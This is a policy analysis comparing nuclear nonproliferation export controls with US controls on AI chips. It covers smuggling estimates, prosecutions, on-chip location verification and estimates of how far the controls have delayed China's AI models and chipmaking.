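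Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economic system held the country back more than CoCom did. Factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk new methods. Managers at one chemical plant made the British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve to specify using both hands and the number of turns. Chinese companies have been much better at absorbing and improving foreign technology, as they did with solar panels and batteries. If Soviet weakness accounts for much of CoCom's apparent success, similar controls should achieve less against China.

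The worst dispute among the allies followed Poland's declaration of martial law in 1981. The United States imposed sanctions that also applied to European companies involved in a Soviet pipeline project. European governments told the companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfill their contracts. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10 percent of the allies' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Lind and Mastanduno therefore oppose creating a new CoCom, which would force such countries to choose sides openly.

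They also suggest that the controls may be speeding up Chinese innovation. Asia Society's *America's technology siege is working* rejects the view that the controls have backfired in this way. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, points out that China was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips before the controls began. Argentina and Brazil likewise wanted a complete nuclear fuel cycle long before suppliers refused them anything, but the refusals still affected what they built and when. The chip controls could similarly have added money and urgency to an effort China had already begun.

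### Lithography machines as enrichment plants

Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to fissile material, but Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that chips do the processing. That makes a chip more like a centrifuge, a data center more like an enrichment plant, and a trained model more like the enriched uranium. Unlike uranium, a model can be copied, and running it takes far less compute than training it, so a buyer who gets a trained model may not need a data center.

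If AI chips are like fissile material, the lithography machines used to make them are like enrichment plants. ASML sells only a few dozen EUV machines a year, while Nvidia sells millions of AI chips. Each machine is too large to smuggle easily, depends on the maker's engineers, and can help produce chips for many years. A country that imports the machines and learns to copy them has its own supply and can sell to others, whereas a country that imports chips gets only those chips.

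Since the 1970s, nuclear suppliers have sold reactors and fuel but held back the plants that make fissile material. Similar reasoning supports strict limits on the lithography machines used to make AI chips, even if a government is willing to sell some chips. But AI chips differ from reactor fuel in an important way, because they are ready to train a model when they arrive, whereas fuel for a power reactor needs much more enrichment before it can go into a bomb.

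### Property by property

| Property | Fissile material and its plants | Advanced AI chips | Effect on chip control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | 6 to 59 manufacturers of each dual-use item | One to three companies at many steps | Easier: a few governments can close most of the market. |
| Ease of substitution | Nothing replaces the material, but many states could learn to make it | Weaker chips in larger numbers, or better algorithms | Harder: a refusal may only raise the buyer's costs. |
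| Civilian market | Nuclear power, which supplies under 10 percent of the world's energy | Nearly every industry | Harder: suppliers lose more sales, and most buyers are harmless. |
| Obsolescence | Material stays usable for decades | Leading chips fall behind within a few years | Easier against a rival, which has to keep buying to keep up. |
| Detectability | Radiation, and traces from enrichment | No telltale emissions, but large data centers are conspicuous | Harder at a border, but easier at a very large site. |
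| Clear threshold | Enrichment levels and the amount needed for one weapon | Performance limits that officials keep revising | Harder: no amount of compute marks the event to prevent. |
| Whether quantity matters | Most for the first few weapons | At every scale | Easier: a small leak does little harm. |
| Main target | Mostly small and middle-sized states | A rival great power | Harder: the target can build its own industry. |

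Diverted chips are hard to detect. Ansari notes that once a chip is sold, the controls give officials no way to verify who is using it or to detect its diversion through third countries. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At one to two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is between 750,000 and 1.5 million chips. The IAEA's inspections are designed to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, so a nuclear regime that lost material on a comparable scale would have failed completely. The chip controls could still be partly working, because China's developers would probably have bought many more chips without them.

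Whether obsolescence helps depends on the purpose of the controls. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes rapid growth in the computing and memory performance of Nvidia's chips. By the American government's measure, the Blackwell chips announced in 2024 have about seven times the processing power of the A100, introduced four years earlier, so a company with 10,000 A100s has about as much processing power as one with 1,400 Blackwells. If the aim is to keep China behind, the United States can restrict each new generation, and China's old imports will count for less.

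As technology improves, chip controls become less able to keep terrorists from training a dangerous model. Sastry and colleagues expect better hardware and software to keep lowering the cost of any given capability, until people can reach it with uncontrolled chips. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, still needs kilograms of fissile material, as it did in 1945. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their measures would only give governments more time to prepare.

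How well chip controls work depends most on which state they target. A small state cannot realistically build its own EUV machine, so controls on large shipments of chips to it could be tighter than nuclear controls have ever been. China has the engineers, money and domestic market to attempt a complete supply chain. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI further. The controls may still slow China down. How long they do so depends largely on lithography, because without better machines China will struggle to replace the chips it cannot buy.

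China's position also affects whether anyone can control sales to other countries. The Soviet Union joined the nuclear suppliers at their first meetings and shared their interest in keeping the bomb from spreading. China is outside the group of governments that restrict AI chips, and has little reason to help enforce rules aimed at it. If its companies learn to make advanced chips in large numbers, they could sell to countries that Washington refuses to supply, as Pakistan did with centrifuges. Belfield's agreement would then work only if China joined it as a supplier.

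## Catching diversion, from nuclear dual-use goods to smuggled chips

Governments that agree on what to control still have to find out where the goods go, and a buyer may want something that no list covers. In 1976, British officials learned that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, which regulate a motor's electricity supply. Elevators and many factory machines use them. Only some inverters reach the high frequencies that suit centrifuges, and British companies could export even those without a license. Stewart recounts that officials worked out from the attempted purchases that Pakistan was trying to enrich uranium. But they had no ready way to stop the sale of goods that, in one official's words, had "respectable uses, usually outside the nuclear field".

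Britain could block its own exports, though Pakistan might then buy elsewhere. It could also ask other governments to block theirs, or press all the suppliers to control dual-use goods in general. The suppliers' group was the obvious place to do that, but it stopped meeting in 1977. Officials began by asking other manufacturers not to sell. In October 1978 a Department of Trade official reluctantly accepted that licensing inverters was "the only practicable way" to stop a particular sale. The official doubted that controls would work and worried about their effect on ordinary trade.

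Britain then approached five countries that it believed made suitable inverters and six more that might. It left out others that could have made them, including the Soviet Union, India, Israel and Pakistan itself. Two years passed between the first warning and the decision to control the exports, and Pakistan needed little longer than that to get its centrifuges running. By Stewart's account, it had working machines in 1978. An earlier British ban might have delayed the plant, but probably not for long unless the other countries that made inverters had joined it.

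### What inspectors found in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, UN and IAEA inspectors had much wider access in Iraq than ordinary safeguards allow. They found a large secret program that was trying several ways of enriching uranium. One was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used at Oak Ridge during the Second World War. Most specialists regarded it as obsolete, so few people had been watching for purchases for it. Another method used centrifuges, and the team working on it had relied on German companies and engineers. Much of the imported equipment was general-purpose, such as machine tools and power supplies.

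Iraq hid the purpose of many purchases behind front companies, and in 1987 an Iraqi-controlled company bought Matrix Churchill, a British maker of machine tools. But much of the trade was legal, and better detection would not have stopped sales that governments had chosen to allow. The British government licensed Matrix Churchill's exports to Iraq, and the US Commerce Department approved 771 licenses for exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990, worth about $1.5 billion. The US government wanted Iraq to be able to withstand Iran, and officials often accepted the civilian uses that buyers stated.

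### Rules for goods on no list

The suppliers responded to Iraq's program with the dual-use list of 1992, but a list cannot cover every useful pump or power supply. Catch-all controls are meant to fill the gap by regulating sales according to their purpose. Germany adopted one after newspapers reported in January 1989 that a German company had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant. In December 1990 the United States announced a catch-all for goods that could help make missiles or chemical and biological weapons, adding to an older American rule on nuclear uses. A European regulation followed in 1995, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its own version in 2004.

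A catch-all usually applies to an exporter in one of two cases. In the first, the exporter "knows" the goods will serve a forbidden use. American law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and a court can infer that awareness from a seller's deliberate effort not to find out. A company that sells high-frequency inverters to a buyer with no factory, and avoids asking why, can break the law even if nobody mentions centrifuges. In the European Union, an exporter who is aware of such a use has to tell the authorities, who decide whether the export needs a license.

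The second is that the government tells the exporter it needs a license, whatever the exporter believes. Such a catch-all would have let Britain stop the inverters in 1976 with a letter. The United States has also used these letters to restrict sales to whole countries. In August 2022 it told Nvidia to stop selling its best AI chips to China without a license, six weeks before it published the general rule, and it restricted the H20 in the same way in 2025.

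Both methods depend on information. Prosecutors may struggle to prove what a seller knew, especially if the buyer took care to look respectable. A letter binds only the company that receives it, and officials can send one only if they have heard about the sale. Even then, they may hesitate if the letter would reveal how they found out.

### What a check can show

Governments have three main ways to test a buyer's account. One is the end-use certificate, the buyer's signed statement of what the goods are for and where they will be. *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network* (Blackford 2005) describes such a statement as the one concrete condition that the nuclear suppliers' guidelines set for dual-use goods. The certificate proves only that someone was willing to sign it. It is more useful after goods have been diverted, because prosecutors can point to a false certificate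 as a clear lie.

In a pre-license check, officials visit the buyer before they approve the sale. They can learn whether the company exists, has a suitable building and plausibly needs the goods, but not what it will do later. Officials usually make this check only if someone has applied for a license. A visit would have raised doubts about the buyer of AI chips in a Florida prosecution described in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. The buyer was a real-estate firm that, according to prosecutors, had never completed a property deal.

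A post-shipment visit shows that equipment was in the right place on the day of the visit, but only if the inspectors saw the real equipment. In August 2025 the compliance team of Super Micro, an American server manufacturer, recorded 2,107 servers at a customer's site. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw nonworking dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. They also allege that a broker and others altered serial-number labels the night before a Commerce Department inspection that December.

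Blackford points out that reactors and other trigger-list goods come under IAEA safeguards, so inspectors keep returning to check on them, while suppliers have few ways to verify what becomes of dual-use goods. He proposed that states report some dual-use exports to the IAEA, which could compare the reports with what a country had declared. Suppliers of AI chips likewise have few ways to verify what becomes of them, and no international agency could receive such reports about chips.

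### How many chips reached China

Nobody has counted the AI chips smuggled into China, and the published figures are extrapolations from known cases. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that about 140,000 were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It estimates that these chips supplied between 1 and 40 percent of the training compute China acquired that year. Its other evidence includes reports from six news outlets of large-scale smuggling. It also notes that just two of 22 notable models developed only in China were trained on Chinese chips, though Chinese companies could also buy some Nvidia chips legally.

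*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, covers the period to the end of 2025. It measures chips in "H100-equivalents", so one powerful chip counts as several weaker ones. Epoch AI made two estimates of the same quantity.

The first estimate starts with chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s that, according to prosecutors or journalists, were diverted through front companies and other suspect buyers or went missing after being imported. Epoch AI lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. For example, 200,000 known smuggled chips would imply a true total of 250,000 if investigators detect 80 percent of smuggling, or 2 million if they detect 10 percent. Epoch AI used detection rates from 10 to 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent based partly on detection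 rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China's gray market by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 the researchers assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. They added an allowance for buyers who didn't use a dealer and reached a median of about 700,000. Combining the two estimates gave 660,000, roughly a third of China's total AI compute.

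| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000–1,593,000 |

The two organizations' estimates agree fairly well but are not independent, because Epoch AI based its dealer calculation on the CNAS model. Two cases, Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 89 percent of the chips in the first estimate, and investigators have not proved that Megaspeed's chips went to China. It seems safe to conclude that smugglers moved well over 100,000 chips. These could have supplied a fifth of China's AI compute or more than half, depending largely on the detection rate, which is the number researchers know least about.

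### In court

American prosecutors brought few chip cases before 2025 but have brought several large ones since. The largest case involves Super Micro's servers. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, was arrested on March 19, 2026, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. Prosecutors allege that the defendants steered $2.5 billion of servers to a Southeast Asian company that passed most of them on to China. Epoch AI notes that the only specific figure the indictment gives for servers arriving in China is $510 million, for April and May 2025.

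| Case | Alleged scale | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million of chips, including attempted exports | The company and its owner pleaded guilty in 2025 |
| Super Micro servers, New York | $2.5 billion of servers | A broker pleaded guilty in November; Liaw pleaded not guilty; another defendant is at large |
| False end-use certificates | 750 servers worth $170 million | Three arrests in March |
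| California company owner | More than $300 million of servers | Arrested, as reported in October |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 130 servers, 74 of which reached China | Prosecutors charged nine people in August |

Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reported the California arrest. The Taiwanese case is small, but China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) describes it as the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee for illegal exports. Servers of that type usually hold eight chips, so the 74 servers that allegedly reached China would contain 592 chips, enough on their own to exceed the limit in the American remote-access rule of November 2026.

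According to Fortune (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures in twelve months over semiconductor technology smuggled to China. Applied Materials accounted for $252 million of this, for illegally shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment through a Korean subsidiary.

If the authorities catch one sale in four, which is Epoch AI's median assumption, a fine of twice the value of the goods averages out to half their value per sale. Smuggled servers can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so the markup could cover that. The risk of prison is probably a stronger deterrent, at least for people whom American or Taiwanese police can reach, but selling the chips inside China is not a crime there.

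### Who does the checking

The Bureau of Industry and Security has few people for this work. In the mid-2020s it had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, and for years a single officer covered Southeast Asia. It carried out somewhat more than a thousand end-use checks a year, across every kind of controlled product. Much of the checking therefore falls to manufacturers, who lose sales if they check buyers too closely.

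Nvidia's record shows the difficulty. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CyberScoop. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that the company had complied with the rules, according to Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

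Senators pressed Nvidia's Jensen Huang about Megaspeed. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) says that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023 with no customers and no experience running data centers, weeks after the United States barred sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept getting chips from Nvidia's other customers. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, though Megaspeed had blocked some inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

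A small staff could still catch large diversions if it chose what to inspect at random. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press figures that Epoch AI quotes, and Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. If the other 50,000 were missing, and an inspector picked ten serial numbers at random from the import records and asked to see those processors, the chance that all ten would be there is (86/136)¹⁰, or about 1 percent. The inspector would need a right to enter and a way to tell that each processor was genuine. IAEA inspectors have a right to enter by treaty. American officials need the host government's consent, and Nvidia's staff have only the access their contracts give them.

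### A few parts or a great many chips

The two kinds of diversion differ most in scale. Kemp estimated that a small centrifuge plant, able to make enough material for one bomb a year, could cost as little as $20 million. The Super Micro case alone involves $2.5 billion, 125 times as much.

| | Parts for a secret centrifuge plant | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Trade to watch | Ordinary industrial goods from many countries | Millions of chips a year, worth well over $100 billion, from a few companies |
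| Value of a serious diversion | Tens of millions of dollars | Hundreds of millions or billions of dollars |
| Amount that matters | Enough for one working plant | Tens of thousands of chips for a leading training run, far fewer to run a finished model |
| Finding it later | The parts leave no trace, but enriched uranium does | Each chip has its own identity, but owners can keep it offline or out of inspectors' reach |

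Chip smuggling should be easier to notice than nuclear smuggling because it involves so much money and equipment, and because there are fewer sellers to watch. Stopping only some of the shipments also achieves more. Seizing half of a smuggler's chips takes away about half of the compute, while a centrifuge buyer who loses half an order can place it again and end up with the same plant. But officials looking for smuggled chips have less help from other governments, because no treaty obliges Malaysia or China to enforce American chip rules. For nuclear goods, most countries have promised in the NPT not to seek a bomb, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has required all states since 2004 to control nuclear-related exports.

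### Asking a chip where it is

Because chips can communicate, several proposals would have them report their location. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 1,200 kilometers round trip, so the chip is no more than 600 kilometers away. Hainan, the nearest large Chinese island, is about 1,900 kilometers from Singapore, so an answer from there would take more than 12 milliseconds.

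Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer, so ordinary faults cause false alarms rather than missed diversions. The method works less well near a border. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version would need several dozen landmarks and cost less than $1 million over several years, which is little compared with the value of a single smuggled shipment. Nvidia's H100 already has much of the necessary security hardware.

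A determined owner could extract a chip's secret key and use it to answer location checks from another place. A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not respond at all, so officials have to decide whether it has been stolen or is under maintenance. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, and the user may be a Chinese company renting it from abroad. Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *Part III*, a study of hardware for international agreements, that commercial security designs would often be too weak for this kind of work. Chipmakers rush their products to market, and buyers can rarely judge how secure they are.

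Hardware attestation goes further by using a key built into the chip at the factory to prove the chip's identity and which software it loaded at startup, so an inspector could tell a real chip from a dummy. More ambitious versions would also report how much computing the chip had done, or slow it down if its license expired. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to 4 years for developing full on-chip controls and another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. By then today's leading chips would be well out of date, so only the simpler measures could affect the present smuggling.

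### What the makers, the buyers and Congress want

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. However, the company had announced a tool in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country they are in (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026)). The industry's doubts are therefore hard to believe for simple location checks, though more reasonable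 for tamper-proof ones.

Buyers worry about who controls the mechanism. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied building. Friendly governments may not mind proving where their chips are, but if Washington could switch those chips off remotely, it would have power over their hospitals and banks as well as over smugglers. Ansari therefore thinks remote disablement is harder to achieve politically than technically.

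*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, which could be a location signal or "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that inspections on a predictable schedule give the owner time to prepare. The alleged preparations for the Commerce Department's visit in December 2025 suggest that she is right. Cheating would be much harder under random visits combined with attestation than under either alone, and the department could require both.

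McGuire expected Congress to pass the act, along with the two other chip bills before it, by the end of 2026. He also points out that American rules do not stop companies from selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States, a gap that could be closed without new technology. One such firm, the server maker Aivres, was a main supplier to Megaspeed. A tracking requirement would cover only new exports, not chips already in China, whose owners have good reason to refuse an update that added tracking.

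## How much delay chip controls have bought

Chinese developers use smuggled and rented chips to replace some of the computing power the controls deny them, so the number of blocked sales is a poor measure of how much the controls slow China down. As with nuclear programs, the delay is measured against what would have happened without controls. It is very different for AI models, the total stock of compute, and the ability to make advanced chips. China is months behind the United States in models but years behind in chipmaking, and people who argue about whether the controls work are often talking about different things.

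### Two to eight months behind in models

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days each leading open-weight model, which anyone can download, lagged behind the first publicly available closed model with the same score on an index of many tests. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, customers had been able to use Kimi online since October 23, so the lag was 52 days when it first went on sale.

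The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found longer lags. It gives models the same tasks and estimates each model's ability from which tasks it solves and how hard they are. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated this Chinese model, released in June 2026, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. In May, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind.

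| Measurement | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and leading American models | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Raschka, November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 months at release |

The choice of tests explains part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 sets of test questions and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public sets but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot train their models to pass. Easy tests also hide gaps between models. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent, but on a private programming test GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

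The gap is even wider in some dangerous skills. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in a web browser's software. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Six months is a reasonable middle estimate for the gap in overall ability, but the true figure may be larger because American companies may have stronger unreleased models.

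### About a tenth of the world's compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and estimates of domestic production to work out where AI chips ended up. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips it made itself.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead adds up China's sources of chips, measured in H100-equivalents. It counts about 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers, 460,000 bought legally from abroad, 452,000 smuggled in, and 1,026,000 that Chinese companies can use in data centers overseas. The total is about 2.8 million (likely range 1.8 to 4.8 million), or 14 percent of the world's 20 million. Without the overseas chips, China's share would be 9 percent, close to Epoch AI's figure. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI.

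China's share is probably falling. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, and that Nvidia will produce 23 million. If those were the only additions, China's share would fall from 14 percent to about 8 percent in a year. Other Chinese chipmakers and further rentals would slow the fall, while Google's and Amazon's own chips would speed it up.

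### Making chips without EUV machines

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing power of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as TSMC does in the process Nvidia is using for its next chips.

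SMIC and Huawei do not publish their yield, the share of chips that work, but Huawei's designs suggest it is a problem. Huawei shrank its main processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from about 665 to 400 square millimeters. Defects fall at random across a silicon wafer, so the share of dies without one is roughly e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the die's area in square centimeters. If SMIC had 0.2 defects per square centimeter, about 26 percent of the larger dies would work and 45 percent of the smaller ones.

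Huawei's main shortage is now high-bandwidth memory, which the United States also restricts, rather than processors. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that a third of this would be enough for millions of Huawei's dies. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a third of them with foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. Forkast reports that without more foreign memory Huawei might struggle to make even 1 million. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone.

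China is also trying to build its own EUV lithography machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI expects Chinese EUV machines after 2030. ASML took well over a decade to go from its first prototype to machines that could make chips commercially, though a team that already knows the design can work should need less time.

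### What Chinese developers say they lack

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the best closed models and attributed this to training with less compute. Developers have some reason to exaggerate a shortage that excuses their results, but a company trying to attract customers gains little by admitting a weakness in its product.

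The most specific evidence concerns the American rule on overseas data centers from November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Its rival Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. American companies' efforts to stop competitors from training on their models' answers had already delayed the release, and the new rule could push it into 2027. Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026) adds that Moonshot gave up a contract to rent Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and that Tencent expects a delay to its own model.

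Doubling the time between releases would less than double the lag. Suppose Moonshot's new models are always two months behind on the day they come out. With six months between releases, the lag grows from two months to eight before the next one, and averages five. With twelve months between releases, it grows to fourteen and averages eight. Losing overseas computing would therefore add about three months to the average lag, or more if the new models were also weaker when they came out. China as a whole would fall less far behind if other developers released good models in between.

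The Moonshot forecast comes from unnamed people and describes the worst case, because the rule requires licenses and does not ban overseas rentals outright. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

### What the controls do for Huawei

The same restrictions have given Chinese chipmakers customers they might not otherwise have won. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, 2026). Chinese suppliers had 41 percent of the country's AI server market in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*), and Tom's Hardware quoted a forecast that they would have about half of the market for high-end AI chips in 2026. These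 sales pay for better designs, and customers who have to use Huawei's chips help find faults in its software.

In May 2024 the Chinese state also set up its third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), as much as the first two combined. It had set up those two in 2014 and 2019, though, before the American controls on AI chips.

Beijing has even turned down chips to protect this effort. Forkast reports that the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to ten large Chinese companies in May 2026, but that the deals stalled because they still needed Chinese approval. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. China's government has therefore chosen some of the present shortage, though it might not have done so if it had never had reason to fear being cut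 off.

Opponents of the controls also argue that lost sales leave American companies with less to spend on research. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia had about $17 billion in sales in China and spent roughly a tenth of its revenue on research. If it had lost all its Chinese sales and cut research in proportion, it would have spent about $1.7 billion less. But Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so it could have sold most of the chips meant for China to other buyers. The argument is stronger for makers of chipmaking equipment, which have long relied more on Chinese buyers, and it would apply to Nvidia if demand elsewhere fell.

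### How much of the gap would exist anyway

Chinese models were already behind before October 2023, while Chinese companies could still legally buy Nvidia's A800 and H800. American developers also had more money. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. But China might have closed the gap by now if it had been able to keep buying those chips, so the early lag does not show that controls had no effect.

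The length of the delay depends mostly on how much compute China would have bought without the controls. One assumption is that money was the main limit, and that China would have had only 25 percent more compute than it has now. The other is that China would have 25 percent of the world's compute instead of 10 percent, or two and a half times as much. The 25 percent share is the top of the range Nvidia gave in 2023 for the portion of its data-center sales going to China and a few smaller restricted markets.

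Assuming China's compute doubles every year, chip controls have delayed its total compute by about 4 months if it would otherwise have had 25 percent more, and by about 16 months if it would otherwise have had two and a half times as much.

The effect on models is smaller. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, which is a little under three doublings, and its models are about six months ahead. If compute explains the whole lead, each doubling adds about two months to it. China would then narrow the gap by less than one month with 25 percent more compute, and by nearly three months with two and a half times as much. By the same rule, China would fall back about 1.4 months if it lost every chip it uses overseas. Moonshot's forecast implies about three months, perhaps because the company depends on rented chips more than most.

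This is a rough rule based on a single comparison. It probably overstates the effect of compute, because American developers also have more money and experience. It could understate that effect if Chinese developers have kept up by learning from American models and can no longer do so. If the shortage led them to find efficient methods they would otherwise have missed, the controls may have barely delayed their models.

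The most important refusal for advanced chips came before the American rules of 2022. SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018, but the Dutch government never let ASML deliver it. TSMC began making chips with EUV in 2019. If SMIC had needed five to eight years longer than TSMC to learn to use the machine, it would have started making such chips between 2024 and 2027. If a Chinese machine lets SMIC make them in 2031, the delay is four to seven years.

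| Capability | Low estimate of delay | High estimate of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | Under 1 month | 3 months |
| Total compute | 4 months | 16 months |
| Chips made with EUV machines | 4 years | 7 years |

The refusal to sell EUV machines to China delayed its chips for years, but it has probably also brought forward a Chinese EUV machine, because SMIC would have had little reason to wait for one if it could buy a better machine from ASML. If the Chinese machine works, the refusal will have helped to end the West's monopoly on EUV machines.

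### Months in AI and years in nuclear programs

Nuclear controls probably delayed import-dependent governments with an active weapons program by one to five years. Chip controls have delayed chips made with EUV machines by at least as long, but have delayed AI models by only a fraction of that. Chipmaking resembles the nuclear cases because a buyer without the machine has no quick substitute. An AI developer with too few chips can use them for longer, rent others or find a better method.

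A month's delay matters more in AI, however, because models change greatly in half a year, whereas Pakistan's bomb would have been much the same weapon two years earlier or later. Epoch AI finds that the best models have improved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, so a given lag in months now means a larger difference in ability. In 2026 open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, a gap that Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If American models can break into a system that Chinese ones cannot, even a three-month lead gives the system's owners time to repair it.

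That benefit depends on someone making the repairs. In the nuclear cases, delay mattered most when a government changed or a rivalry eased before the bomb was ready. Nothing similar seems likely in China within three months. The United States could use the time to strengthen its defenses, test its models more carefully or negotiate from a stronger position. If American companies only use the time to release the next model sooner, the controls will have given them a commercial lead but done little for safety.

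### Evidence to watch for by the end of 2028

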